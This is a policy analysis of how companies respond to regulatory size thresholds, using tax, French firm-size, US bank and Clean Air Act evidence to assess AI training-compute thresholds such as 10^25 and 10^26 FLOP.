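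The result depends on k as much as on C. If a company has enough revenue at stake that k is $2 billion, a $10 million duty holds back only runs up to 1.11T. For a small developer with a k of $50 million, the same duty holds back runs up to 1.88T. Bunching should therefore be more common among small developers than large ones, as long as the law covers both. A developer that can cheaply replace the lost compute with better data or longer reasoning also has a lower k.

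The formula assumes that the developer knows its best size in advance, can stop exactly at T, counts its compute honestly and would comply in full above the line. It also treats C as constant across runs and becomes unreliable for very deep cuts. It further assumes that stopping at T always removes the duties. If a regulator designated half of the models just under the line, stopping would save only $5 million on average, and the range would shrink to 1.25T.

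Cutting a training run from 1.37T to T makes the model only slightly less capable. At the rate that Mertens and colleagues measured, the model from the larger run would score about 53 percent on a test where the model from the smaller run scored 50. But the public would lose all the evaluations and security measures attached to the threshold.

Phasing in the cost would weaken the incentive to stay below the cutoff. If the cost rose with the logarithm of compute, from zero at the cutoff T to $10 million at 2T, only developers planning runs between T and about 1.07T would shrink them to the cutoff. Developers planning larger runs within the phase-in range would cut them by about 7 percent but would still be subject to the duties.

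### How economists measure bunching

Nobody can observe what firms would have done without a cutoff, so economists infer it from firms further from the cutoff. They sort firms into narrow bins by size, set aside the bins near the cutoff and fit a smooth curve to the rest. Extending the curve across the excluded bins gives the number of firms to expect there without a cutoff. They then measure the excess of firms below the cutoff and the shortfall above it.

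Here is how that would look for AI if a regulator had records of several thousand models. The counts are invented.

| Training compute | Expected | Observed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9T to T | 100 | 190 | +90 |
| T to 1.1T | 92 | 30 | −62 |
| 1.1T to 1.2T | 85 | 64 | −21 |
| 1.2T to 1.3T | 79 | 72 | −7 |

The 90 extra models below the cutoff match the 90 missing above it. Each bin would normally hold about 100 models, so this is the excess we would expect if every developer planning to exceed the cutoff by up to 9 percent had stayed just below it instead.

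But 30 of the expected 92 models remain in the first bin above the cutoff, even though stopping below it would have cost their developers very little. If those developers did not know the rule or could not adjust in time, only about two thirds of developers were able to respond. Correcting for this widens the range from 9 to about 13 percent. With k at $200 million, this range implies a compliance cost of about $1.6 million. A regulator that knew k could therefore estimate a rule's burden from companies' behavior, without relying on what they report.

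The correction comes from Kleven and Waseem's *Using Notches to Uncover Optimization Frictions and Structural Elasticities* (2013), a study of income tax in Pakistan. Each tax bracket's rate there applied to the taxpayer's whole income, as in the rupee example above. Records of everyone who filed a personal income tax return from 2006 to 2008 showed clear bunching below the notches and gaps above them.

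Many people nevertheless stayed in the ranges where earning less would have left them with more money. According to Kleven and Waseem's earlier draft, *Behavioral Responses to Notches* (2012), about 90 percent of wage earners and 50 to 80 percent of the self-employed in those ranges did not respond. People who had filed before made this mistake less often. A 2008 reform in effect replaced the wage earners' notches with kinks. The bunching disappeared, and the new kinks produced no statistically significant bunching.

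Kinks have weak effects elsewhere too. Saez (2010), in *Do Taxpayers Bunch at Kink Points?*, examined American tax returns and found bunching only at the income where people start to owe tax and at the first kink in the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment to low earners. Only the self-employed bunched at the credit's kink. A simple model of tax evasion could explain their bunching, so some of them may have changed the income they reported rather than what they earned.

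AI developers would probably respond to a notch more reliably than Pakistani wage earners did, because they plan large training runs carefully and employ lawyers. Still, a lack of bunching in a law's first year or two would be weak evidence that developers consider the duties a small burden.

### French firms with 49 employees

The best-known evidence on firms comes from France, where many duties start at 50 employees. These included setting up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3 percent of payroll, forming a health and safety committee and sharing profits with workers. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) uses tax records covering all French firms from 1995 to 2007. Its main estimates are for manufacturers in 2000.

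The number of firms normally falls with size along a curve called a power law. Garicano and colleagues fitted a power law that could break at 50 employees. They found a pile-up of firms at 49, a shortage from 50 to about 59, and fewer firms than expected at every larger size. They calculated that the duties cost a firm the same as a 2.3 percent tax on labour. Firms with 49 employees were also more likely to stay the same size. Twelve percent of them did so for two years running, compared with 4 percent of firms at 47 and 2 percent at 52.

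They estimated the total cost to France at 3.4 percent of GDP, or 1.3 percent if wages could fall freely. The larger figure came mainly from higher unemployment. The total cost can therefore be large even when few firms bunch below a cutoff, because most of the burden may fall on firms that stay above it.

A later study questioned whether the pile-up was real. The tax records contained the number of employees each firm declared, which had no direct effect on its tax bill. Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022), in *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, recalculated that number from payroll records, where errors can bring heavy fines, and the spike at 49 disappeared.

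The share of firms declaring too few employees jumped from about 50 percent to 70 percent at the cutoff. Firms with 50 employees were especially likely to leave out one, and firms with 51 to leave out two, which is hard to explain as careless counting. Underreporting also seems to have helped firms avoid works councils. The share of firms with a works council, or trying to elect one, rose from about 25 to 60 percent once the *declared* number passed 49. Unions and employees often had no other public figure to rely on.

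Garicano and colleagues had considered misreporting and doubted that it mattered much. They pointed out that the state employed 2,190 inspectors and that workers are hard to hide. They also found that investment per worker rose near the cutoff, as it would if firms were buying machines to avoid hiring. But a firm that employs 51 people and declares 49 will also appear to invest more per worker, so this evidence does not rule out misreporting. Their tax estimate relies more on the shortage of larger firms than on the spike, and they obtained similar results from payroll data. The spike at 49 therefore comes mostly from how firms report their headcount, but the cost of the duties to larger firms is still disputed.

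For AI, the declared headcount corresponds to the compute figure a developer reports, and the payroll records correspond to logs of chip use. The European Commission's 30 percent tolerance for compute estimates is almost as wide as the range in which a $10 million duty would give a developer reason to shrink its training run. A cluster of reported figures just under 10^25 could therefore mean that developers trained smaller models, or that they chose the lower of two honest estimates.

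A regulator could repeat the French comparison by collecting both estimates from developers near the cutoff. If developers chose the lower estimate much more often when the higher one crossed 10^25, the cluster would come at least partly from reporting. The remedy would then be a stricter counting rule, since developers would also cluster below a new cutoff.

### What the data on AI models can show

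Nobody appears to have published a bunching study of AI models near 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. The closest thing to usable data is Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP, which had 33 entries in mid-2025. It gives numerical compute estimates for 25 of them, and six of those are between 1.0 × 10^25 and 1.2 × 10^25, where developers avoiding the cutoff should have left a gap.

This is weak evidence that developers ignore the line. The European duties for models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP began only in August 2025, after the developers of these models had made their plans. The list also leaves out most models just below the line, so nobody can use it to count an excess there.

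Even the six are uncertain. Inflection AI said that it trained Inflection-2.5 with 40 percent of the compute used for GPT-4, which works out to 8.4 × 10^24. Epoch AI listed the model at 10^25 anyway, because it outperformed an earlier Inflection model trained with that much. Inflection had reported exactly 1.0 × 10^25 for the earlier model. Such round figures are another difficulty, because developers may aim for round numbers or round their published figures, and the legal cutoffs are round numbers too.

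Epoch AI's estimates of training compute from benchmark scores are off by a factor of 2.2 on average, far more than the factor of 1.37 between the cutoff and the end of the predicted gap. In Garicano and colleagues' model of French firms, errors of roughly a factor of 1.65 were enough to make the effect of a cutoff almost impossible to see.

Benchmark estimates also often place a model above the cutoff when its developer stayed below it through efficient training, and these models matter most for measuring bunching. In Epoch AI's own accuracy check, the estimate for Qwen-2.5 72B was 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, but the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24.

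Exact figures would not help much with so few models. Suppose that without the law, developers would have trained 20 models between 10^26 and 10^27 FLOP, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. About 14 percent of them, or fewer than three, would fall between 10^26 and 1.37 × 10^26. Even if nobody avoided the cutoff, that range would be empty by chance 5 percent of the time. With a compliance cost of $1 million, the predicted gap would be narrower and would be empty by chance 41 percent of the time.

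The sample will grow. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. But for 2023, its data included training compute for only 44 of 70 notable models. If developers that trim their runs to stay below a cutoff are also more likely to keep the figures secret, the data will be missing the models most useful for detecting bunching.

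A developer may also train a model just below the line for reasons other than avoiding the law. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's training compute, an estimated 3 percent under 10^25 FLOP, is consistent with bunching, but the company may have had a limited supply of chips or found a way to reach the ability it wanted with less compute. Hardware has held back other developers. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reported that only one data centre was thought large enough for a run of around 10^27 FLOP. Some of the Claude models that Anthropic trained with less than 10^26 FLOP were well below that line, whereas bunching would put them just under it.

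More efficient training methods would let developers use less compute at every scale, while avoidance should leave a pile-up of models just under the legal line and a gap just above it. Avoidance should also appear only once the line is law or developers expect it to be, and mainly among companies that sell where it applies. With too few models for a statistical test, a regulator would learn more from developers' planning documents. A record that a company budgeted a run at 1.2T and cut it to 0.98T after a legal review would be better evidence of avoidance than any curve fitted to 20 models.

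### How a second test changes the incentive

Adding a use test gives a developer another way to avoid the duties. Suppose a company plans a model above the compute line and wants to sell it for medical diagnosis, a listed use. Under a both-tests rule, it can avoid the duties by shrinking the training run or giving up the medical customers, and it will choose whichever costs less. Under an either-test rule, it would have to do both. The table again assumes that k is $200 million and that complying costs $10 million.

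| Planned run | Cost of shrinking to T | Cost of giving up the use | Both-tests rule | Either-test rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2T | $3.3 million | $8 million | Shrinks the run | Complies |
| 1.5T | $16.4 million | $8 million | Gives up the use | Complies |
| 1.5T | $16.4 million | $40 million | Complies | Complies |
| 1.2T | $3.3 million | $2 million | Gives up the use | Does both |

Under a compute test alone, the company in the second row would not shrink its training run, because that would cost more than complying. A both-tests rule lets it avoid regulation by dropping its medical customers while keeping the large model. Under an either-test rule, a company that meets both tests would have to make both changes to avoid regulation. Most would not, though the last row shows that a company with little to lose from either change can still do so. For a model with no listed use, an either-test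 rule gives the same incentive as a compute test alone.

A company may not have to give up the use in practice. It could sell the same model to the same hospitals as a general assistant, which might cost little more than new advertising. People do shift between legal categories to save money. Pakistan taxed people at the lower rates for wage earners if less than half of their income came from self-employment, and Kleven and Waseem found an excess of taxpayers just below that cutoff.

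Under a tiered rule, avoiding one trigger saves only the cost of that trigger's duties. If the $10 million compliance cost were split equally between compute duties and medical duties, only companies planning runs of up to 1.25T would shrink them to stay below the compute cutoff. The company in the first row would still shrink its run, since that costs $3.3 million and saves $5 million. But it would keep its medical customers and carry out the medical duties, because giving up those customers would cost more.

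Under a both-tests rule, a study that measured only training compute would underestimate avoidance. The company in the second row trains its model at full size, so it doesn't add to the bunching below the cutoff. A regulator would also have to check whether large models were missing from the listed uses, and whether hospitals were using "general assistants" for diagnosis.

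## What bank size thresholds and designations show

Banking offers better evidence than AI on how companies respond to a threshold, because American banks have faced several since 2010. Regulators use a bank's total assets, mostly its loans and bonds, as a proxy for its systemic importance, the damage its failure would do to other banks and the economy. The Congressional Research Service's *Over the Line* describes asset thresholds as objective, transparent and fairly hard to game, but warns that a single yes-or-no criterion can create "cliff" effects that distort banks' behavior.

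A size threshold for banks is as hard to choose as a compute threshold for AI. The Congressional Research Service's *Bank Systemic Risk Regulation* (2017) explains that each bank is only slightly larger than the next and that banks differ in many other ways, so there is no particular size at which a bank becomes systemically important. *How Arbitrary Thresholds Distort Financial Markets* (2026) accepts thresholds based on measurable risks but objects to using size as a proxy for risk without enough evidence.

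Assets should still be a better proxy for risk than compute is. A larger bank's failure hurts more depositors and borrowers, whereas the compute used to train a model harms nobody until someone uses the model. If asset thresholds miss dangerous banks, compute thresholds will probably miss dangerous models at least as often.

### From one threshold to four categories

The Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in 2010 after the financial crisis, set the main threshold at $50 billion. Banks above it faced stricter rules on capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses, and on liquidity, the cash and easily sold assets a bank can use to repay depositors. They also had to take stress tests, which estimate how a bank would cope with a severe recession.

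In 2018, Congress raised the general threshold to $250 billion. The law firm Simpson Thacher (2019) notes that Congress also told the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, to consider factors other than size when deciding which rules to apply to banks with at least $100 billion. In response, the Federal Reserve's *Prudential Standards for Large Bank Holding Companies, Savings and Loan Holding Companies* (2019) created four categories. The table combines the cutoffs in Cleary Gottlieb's *Agencies Adopt Final Rules Tailoring Enhanced Prudential Standards* and Covington's *Federal Reserve Releases Final Tailoring Rules* (2019) with the liquidity rule for each category.

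| Category | Which banks | Share of the full liquidity requirement |
|---|---|---|
| I | American banks on the list of global systemically important banks | 100% |
| II | $700 billion in assets, or $100 billion in assets and $75 billion in cross-border activity | 100% |
| III | $250 billion in assets, or $100 billion in assets and $75 billion in nonbank assets, off-balance-sheet exposure or short-term wholesale funding | 100% with at least $75 billion in short-term wholesale funding, otherwise 85% |
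| IV | Other banks with at least $100 billion in assets | 70% with at least $50 billion in short-term wholesale funding, otherwise none |

Off-balance-sheet exposure includes promises such as unused credit lines. Short-term wholesale funding is money a bank has borrowed for a short time, mainly from companies and investors. The kinds likely to be withdrawn fastest count for more. These measures depend on what a bank does, so they resemble a use test more than a size test.

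Category III works as an either-test rule with a minimum size. A bank with $120 billion in assets, $80 billion of them outside its banking business, is in Category III and has stricter rules than a bank with $240 billion and a plainer business, which is in Category IV. An AI law could copy this by covering any model above 10^26 FLOP, plus models above 10^25 FLOP that have many users or a listed use. It would cover the hypothetical model B, which has millions of users, but not the tiny triage classifier, which is below the 10^25 minimum.

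The Category IV liquidity requirement is a both-tests rule because it applies only to banks that are large and also rely heavily on short-term wholesale funding.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) served technology startups and their investors. Its parent company's assets grew from about $71 billion at the end of 2019 to $211 billion two years later, as startups deposited the money they had raised. The bank put much of it into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. In March 2023 it announced a $1.8 billion loss on bond sales. Depositors withdrew $42 billion the next day and asked for about $100 billion more the following morning, when regulators closed the bank. The journalist Liezel Once (2026) reports in *Fed supervisors knew SVB was vulnerable — and failed to act* that 94 percent of its deposits were uninsured.

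SVB had about $212 billion in assets, which put it in Category IV. Its short-term wholesale funding was below $50 billion by the Federal Reserve's measure, so the liquidity requirement did not apply. It could also leave unrealised losses on its bonds out of its regulatory capital. vLex's *Bank Regulatory News and Trends* notes that the 2019 rules moved stress tests for such banks to every other year, and SVB's first test was not due until 2024.

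The additional measures did not help because they tracked a different weakness. None directly counted uninsured deposits, or how many depositors belonged to one industry and might all leave together, so a bank could be dangerously exposed to a run and still be below every $75 billion cutoff.

The Federal Reserve published its own review in April 2023, led by Michael Barr, its vice chair for supervision. It concluded that SVB's board and managers failed to manage their risks, and that supervisors did not fully appreciate the bank's vulnerabilities as it grew and did too little about the ones they found (Federal Reserve, 2023). In its fourth conclusion, the Federal Reserve blamed the 2019 categories and a change in supervisory policy. *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*, a post by the blogger bankregblog, quotes the part saying that the policy change had "impeded effective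 supervision by reducing standards".

Reg Report's *Bank's board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB* (2023) quotes the review's conclusion that stricter rules "may not have prevented the firm's failure" but would probably have made the bank more resilient. Under the rules before 2019, SVB would have had to act sooner, since the review estimated that it would have been about 9 percent short of the required liquid assets in December 2022. But no liquidity rule requires a bank to hold enough cash to repay most of its deposits in two days. The stress tests of the time also assumed falling interest rates, so an earlier test would probably have missed the rate increase that hurt SVB.

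American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa From the Fed* accepted the criticism of the managers and supervisors but would have named inflation and the Federal Reserve's rate increases as the third factor, in place of the 2018 law. Barr's successor, Michelle Bowman, called for an independent review in June 2023, according to *Speech by Vice Chair for Supervision Bowman on initial findings* (Bowman, 2026). The consulting firm Starling Advisory Group carried it out. Its initial findings, from September 2026, were that supervisors knew or should have known about the weaknesses by March 2022, and that examiners thought it personally safer to do nothing than to risk acting wrongly. Bowman said that the duty to tailor regulation to different banks had not caused the delays.

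A second set of findings followed in November. According to EconoTimes' *Fed's Bowman details bank supervision overhaul after SVB failure*, Starling found that supervisors had taken substantial action but had not fixed the problems, because the Board in Washington and the regional Reserve Banks shared responsibility.

Senator Elizabeth Warren called the September report an attempt to rewrite history and prepare for more deregulation. The Federal Reserve did not release it in full. *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later* (Campbell, 2026) describes the preliminary version as an assessment of three earlier government reviews, so it added little new evidence. *The Fed should finally admit that deregulatory tailoring failed* (Appel, 2026) argues that decisions by the Federal Reserve's Board made the failure possible. Congress had let the Board apply stricter rules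 to banks with at least $100 billion in assets, so the exemption from the liquidity requirement was the Board's choice.

Both reviews came from officials with an interest in the result, since Barr wanted tougher rules and Bowman wants to raise the thresholds. But the reviews' main claims are compatible. Starling's finding concerns why supervisors were slow, while Barr's review also covers how much capital and liquidity SVB had to hold. The rules left the bank with less of both, and supervisors who could see that failed to make it change. A lower threshold would have helped with capital and liquidity, but it would not have made supervisors act on information they already had.

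### Banks near $10 billion and $50 billion

Dodd-Frank also set a threshold at $10 billion. Banks above it faced annual stress tests, examinations by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and a cap on the fees they collect when customers pay by card, according to the New York Fed's blog Liberty Street Economics (2016). The blog notes that there were many stories of banks avoiding the threshold, and it reports some evidence to support them.

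In *Differential bank behaviors around the Dodd–Frank Act size thresholds*, Bouwman, Hu and Johnson (2018) found that share price reactions implied investors expected the law to cost banks above the thresholds more. Banks just below the thresholds increased their assets and loans more slowly than other banks and charged higher interest on some loans. This suggests that these banks did more than relabel assets, since their borrowers paid part of the cost.

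Banks often avoided the $10 billion threshold only temporarily, slowing their growth as they approached it and then speeding up. *Bright Lines*, by Nicoletti, Iselin and Ballew, compares banks that approached $10 billion after Dodd-Frank with similar banks before it. The later group was significantly more likely to buy another bank, paid more for it and chose larger targets. This makes sense if much of the compliance cost is fixed, because crossing by a wide margin spreads that cost over more assets. A cost of $10 million a year is about 0.1 percent of assets for a bank with $10.1 billion, but only 0.07 percent for one with $15 billion.

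An AI developer could behave similarly. If a company has kept several models just below 10^25 FLOP and then decides to accept the duties that apply above that threshold, its next model may be several times larger. A regulator that planned for gradual growth would face a much more capable model than it expected, from a company with no experience of those duties.

The 2019 categories, which replaced a single $50 billion threshold, also provide a test of whether several small steps cause less avoidance than one large one. *The Effect of Size Thresholds on Large Banks* (Siedlarek and Wang, 2026) studied large banks from 2016 to 2023 and found that the new framework reduced bunching. The theory of notches predicts this, but the reform also removed many duties from banks between $50 billion and $100 billion, which would reduce bunching at the old threshold even without smaller steps above it.

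Some banks still seem to keep their assets below the new thresholds. Advisor Perspectives (2025) counted five regional banks within $50 billion of the $250 billion threshold and another six just below $100 billion in early 2025. With so few banks, chance could explain part of the pattern.

Companies may also exaggerate what rules cost them. Economists who infer the cost of Dodd-Frank from how banks cluster below its thresholds find that it is substantial, but well below banks' own estimates. Legislators should expect a similar bias when AI developers tell them what an audit would cost.

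### Raising the bank thresholds in 2026

Fixed thresholds also cover more banks as prices rise and the economy grows. In EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*, Bowman argues that a bank's burden can increase this way even if its relative size and risk stay the same. Some of the Federal Reserve's dollar thresholds have not changed in four decades. The Federal Reserve is preparing a proposal to adjust the thresholds in its own regulations every five years for inflation and economic growth.

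*美联储，酝酿大动作：通通上调* (Securities Times, 2026), a Chinese newspaper's summary of a Reuters report, gives the likely new thresholds. The threshold for some of the stricter rules would rise from $100 billion to about $150 billion, and the highest threshold would rise from $700 billion to about $960 billion or $1 trillion. Both changes are supposed to follow nominal GDP, the size of the economy in current prices. But going from $700 billion to $960 billion is a 37 percent increase, which would raise the $100 billion threshold only to $137 billion.

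Banks say that crossing $100 billion in assets costs them tens of millions of dollars a year. For a bank of that size that earns 1 percent on its assets, $50 million would be 5 percent of annual profit, enough to delay a merger but not to make it pointless. Banks with assets between $50 billion and $700 billion announced only 33 purchases of other banks in the past decade. Supporters of the change expect it to lead to more purchases, while critics expect it to reduce competition and increase systemic risk.

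The Federal Reserve can't change every threshold itself. Congress would have to amend the general $250 billion threshold and the requirement to stress-test banks in the $100 billion group. Senator Katie Britt introduced a bill in September to index bank thresholds. *Sen. Britt to introduce GOP-led indexing bill* (Williams, 2026) describes it as a boost for indexing in the Senate Banking Committee.

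Indexing keeps a threshold at the same relative size, which makes sense if a bank's danger depends on its share of the financial system. It would not add a measure that the rule lacks. SVB had more than $200 billion in assets, so it would also have been above a $150 billion threshold, but its uninsured deposits would still not have counted on their own.

### Global banks that shrink at the end of the year

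The world's largest banks face a more elaborate test. The Basel Committee, a group of bank regulators from many countries, scores each one for systemic importance. The score combines fourteen indicators in five groups, including size, complexity and cross-border activity (ECB, 2023). Banks with high enough scores go on the list of global systemically important banks, in one of five buckets, and those in higher buckets must hold more capital.

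Each indicator measures a bank's share of the total for a large sample of banks, and regulators use year-end figures. Suppose a bank scores 240 and the second bucket starts at 230. If the bank cuts every indicator by 5 percent in December, its score falls to about 228 and it drops into the first bucket. According to SUERF's *Is window dressing by banks systemically important*, moving down a bucket lowers a bank's capital requirement by at least 0.5 percentage points. For a bank with €600 billion of risk-weighted assets, that is at least €3 billion.

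The bank can then return to its normal size in January, a practice called window dressing. But if every other bank in the sample also cuts its indicators by 5 percent, each bank's share stays the same and the first bank's score is still 240. Cuts by competitors therefore give a bank a reason to cut further.

*Behind the Scenes of the Beauty Contest* (Behn, Mangiante and colleagues, 2022) found that systemically important banks reduced a range of activities at year-end and had lower capital requirements as a result. The effect was larger for banks that had more to gain and for those that could adjust their balance sheets more easily. A study of EU banks, described in Investment Executive, compared year-end systemic importance scores with estimates for other quarters and found that scores fell systematically at year-end. A few banks appear to have stayed off the list of systemically important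 banks in some years as a result.

Banks have other reasons to shrink in December, such as taxes and lower customer demand. FX Markets' *Basel Committee prepares crackdown on bank ‘window dressing’* reports that window dressing accounts for around half of the year-end contractions that the committee's researchers observed. As a remedy, the EU study favours using averages instead of figures from a single date.

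Using averages also delays stricter rules. Regulators put SVB in Category IV only after its average assets over four quarters had passed $100 billion, and transition periods then postponed some of the requirements. That delay matters little for a bank that grows 5 percent a year, but SVB tripled in size in two years.

### Designating companies that are not banks

Large insurers and finance companies can also threaten the financial system. Dodd-Frank lets the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of regulators led by the Treasury Secretary, designate such a company as systemically important after considering specific factors. The Federal Reserve then supervises the company. The Council designated four companies: the insurers AIG, Prudential and MetLife, and General Electric's finance arm, GE Capital.

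MetLife challenged its designation in court, and Judge Rosemary Collyer cancelled it on 30 March 2016 (Morgan Lewis, 2016). According to Hughes Hubbard's *Risk is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2016), the Council had ignored what designation would cost and had not followed its own guidance. The Council had promised in that guidance to assess how vulnerable a company was to financial distress, but it assumed that MetLife was in distress and considered what would follow. Treasury Secretary Jack Lew objected that the ruling left one of the world's most interconnected financial companies with "even less oversight than before the financial crisis" (Lincoln Daily News, *MetLife's 'too big to fail' tag is 'arbitrary, capricious': U.S. judge*). The government appealed, then dropped the case in January 2018, more than three years after the designation.

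GE Capital got off the list by shrinking. After its designation in 2013, it sold businesses, cut its assets by more than half and relied less on short-term borrowing. The Council removed the designation in June 2016. General Electric also had commercial reasons to leave finance, so designation was not the only cause, but the case shows that designation can lead a company to reduce its risk as well as bring that risk under supervision. Companies have this incentive only if there is a realistic way off the list. MetLife also considered breaking itself up to get off the list while it challenged its designation in court.

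AIG left the list in 2017 and Prudential in 2018. In December 2019, the Council changed its guidance to prefer regulating risky activities across all companies. It would designate a particular company only if that failed, and only after comparing costs and benefits. The Council reversed these changes in November 2023, under President Biden, making it easier to designate companies again. In December 2025, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the Council should look for regulations that hold back economic growth, so new designations looked unlikely going into 2026.

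This dispute resembles the one between developer-based rules and use tests in AI. Regulating an activity treats competitors equally and does not require a regulator to predict which company will cause trouble. But it can miss a danger that comes from one company combining many activities, each harmless on its own. If designation is the only way to regulate that danger, a change of government can also leave a company with no supervisor for it. A law with both a fixed threshold and a designation power is less exposed to these changes, because the threshold applies whatever the regulator's current policy.

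### Which lessons apply to training compute

The case for smaller steps applies most easily to AI because it depends on how companies weigh costs, whatever the threshold measures. A compute law could start with notification, add evaluations at a higher threshold and require audits above that. SVB's failure also shows that each further test should measure a known route to harm, and a developer's revenue does not measure one.

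Developers could window-dress their revenue, spending and user numbers by lowering them temporarily around a reporting date, but not their training compute, because operations already performed still count afterwards. The FRONTIER Act would reduce the problem by measuring revenue and spending over 36 months, while a law that counted users on a single day would encourage it.

GE Capital ended its designation by selling assets, and a bank can get below a size threshold the same way, but a developer cannot reduce the compute it used to train an existing model. To end its duties, it has to withdraw the model or persuade a regulator that the model is safe, as the EU's AI Act allows in exceptional cases. Without the second option, the developer of a harmless model would keep its duties for as long as the model stayed on the market.

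Asset thresholds are hard to game partly because accounting standards define assets, outside auditors check them and banks report them every quarter. Training compute has none of these safeguards yet, so a compute threshold would probably lead to more misreporting than bank thresholds have.

Banking's approach to updating thresholds is the least useful for AI. If the economy grows 5 percent a year in current prices, an asset threshold is only about 28 percent out of date after five years. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight months, it falls about 180-fold over the same period, so updating a compute threshold every five years would be far too slow. Bank regulators can also take economic growth from official statistics, but estimates of algorithmic progress vary widely, so an AI regulator would have to judge the size of each change itself.

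## What emissions thresholds show

The Clean Air Act, the main US law on air pollution, sets a lower emissions threshold where the air is dirtier, whereas bank regulators apply the same dollar thresholds nationwide. A plant that could emit more than the threshold for its area is a "major source" and has to meet much stricter requirements.

### Thresholds that depend on the local air

Ground-level ozone, the main component of smog, forms when sunlight acts on volatile organic compounds (VOCs), such as paint fumes, and nitrogen oxides (NOx), which come from burning fuel. The U.S. Code's *Classifications and attainment dates* sorts areas that fail the federal ozone standard into five classes by their measured ozone level. *Plan submissions and requirements* sets lower emissions thresholds for the three worst classes than the Clean Air Act's general threshold of 100 tons a year, which applies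 to the other two. The thresholds apply to VOCs and, in most cases, to NOx.

| Class of area | Major source from | Cuts required elsewhere per ton added | Plant that could emit 30 tons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 100 tons a year | 1.1 tons | Minor |
| Moderate | 100 | 1.15 | Minor |
| Serious | 50 | 1.2 | Minor |
| Severe | 25 | 1.3 | Major |
| Extreme | 10 | 1.5 | Major |

A company that wants to build the 30-ton plant in a Severe area must therefore find 39 tons of cuts from other sources nearby, and in an Extreme area 45 tons. (A state can lower both ratios to 1.2 by making all its existing major sources in the area use the best available controls.)

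The threshold in the Act's amount test depends on the context, which makes the Act different from an either-test, both-tests or tiered rule. An AI law built this way might set a compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP for most models and 10^25 FLOP for models sold for medical diagnosis. President Biden's executive order similarly set a lower threshold for models trained on biological data.

The approach suits a harm that depends on its surroundings, since 30 tons of fumes do more damage in a city that already has smog. But a plant can become a major source without changing anything if traffic and other factories push the area into a worse class. The developer of a general model could likewise take on new duties without changing the model, if those duties depended on which customers chose to use it.

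### Plants that accept a cap

The Act counts a plant's potential to emit, which is roughly what it would release running at full capacity all year. Gibson Dunn's *EPA Launches Clean Air Act Resource for Data Centers* explains that a plant whose potential is above the threshold can avoid the major-source process only if it accepts a federally enforceable permit that keeps its potential below that level. Such a plant is called a "synthetic minor" source.

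Suppose a furniture factory's paint shop would emit 120 tons of VOCs a year if it ran day and night, but it runs one shift and emits 40. In a Moderate area, the owner can accept a cap of 95 tons. The cap doesn't reduce the factory's emissions, which could even double. But the factory never emitted close to 120 tons, so the cap mostly corrects an overestimate.

In a Severe area, the cap would have to be below 25 tons, and the owner would need to cut actual emissions, perhaps by switching to water-based paint. The rule would then have worked, because the threshold would have led to cleaner air without a long permit process. If the owner instead capped the shop at 24 tons and moved the painting that emits the other 16 tons to a new shop across town, that would be avoidance. Both shops would be minor sources, and together they would still emit 40 tons in the area.

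A permit for one site cannot show which of these has happened, because that depends on the area's total. CleanTechnica's *EPA Proposes Air Pollution Exemption “Deal” for Data Centers* (2026) reports, citing the environmental group Sierra Club, that Amazon's minor-source permits for data centres in Northern Virginia allow their backup generators to emit 4,200 tons of NOx, about as much as a mid-sized coal plant. Actual emissions are probably far lower, because backup generators normally run very little. Still, a single plant with that allowance would far exceed the threshold for a major source.

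Caps also depend on somebody noticing when a company ignores them. In July 2026, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed a rule titled *Minor New Source Review Program Air Permitting Public Participation Requirements* (2026). According to Rives (2026), in *Air permits for data centers heated topic ahead of EPA rule revision*, the proposal would end the federal requirement that states give notice and hold hearings before they issue minor-source permits. Industry groups and some states argue that the Clean Air Act leaves this choice to the states.

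Rives describes a case in Covington, Georgia, that supports keeping the notices. A notice on the state's website led a local group to investigate a data centre project. Aerial photographs then showed that 36 diesel generators were already in place without an air permit and that another company was installing gas generators, also without one. The state ordered the second company to stop work.

The AI equivalent of a synthetic minor would be a provider that accepts a binding limit on how people use its model. Unlike a clause in its terms of service, the limit would require the provider to block forbidden uses, keep records that a regulator can inspect, and pay a penalty for any breach.

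### Leaving the stricter class

A separate part of the Act covers toxic pollutants such as benzene. A plant is a major source if it could emit 10 tons a year of any one of them or 25 tons of any combination. It must then match the controls used by the cleanest plants in its industry, which often bring its emissions far below the threshold. People have argued for three decades about whether a plant whose emissions fall below the threshold can stop being classified as a major source.

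The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Once In Always In Guidance for Major Sources* traces the dispute. In 1995, EPA decided that any plant still classed as major at its first compliance deadline would stay in that class permanently, a policy known as "once in, always in". The first Trump administration withdrew the policy in 2018 and in 2020 issued a rule that let plants leave the class at any time by accepting an enforceable limit below the threshold. In 2024, the Biden administration kept that option but required plants that emit any of seven especially long-lasting pollutants to keep meeting the stricter standards for those pollutants.

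Congress overturned the 2024 rule with *Public Law 119-20* (2025), which passed the Senate 52 to 46 and the House 216 to 212, according to Senator John Curtis's office. That December, EPA (2025) signed a rule that removed the 2024 limits and restored the 2020 policy. Environmental groups are challenging that policy in the federal appeals court in Washington. Inside EPA's *D.C. Circuit sets schedule in air toxics reclassification case* (2025) reports that the court asked for the groups' opening brief by January 2026 and left the definition of potential to emit for a separate case.

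Curtis, who sponsored the resolution, argues that the 2024 rule discouraged companies from cutting emissions because they would face the same burden however much they cut. The Harvard programme worries that plants will run their controls less once they are no longer classed as major sources. Suppose controls cut a plant's benzene emissions from 30 tons to 3. If the plant is then reclassified as a minor source with a cap just under 10 tons, it can triple its emissions and keep that status. EPA estimated the increase in emissions from the 2020 rule at 919 to 1,258 tons a year nationwide.

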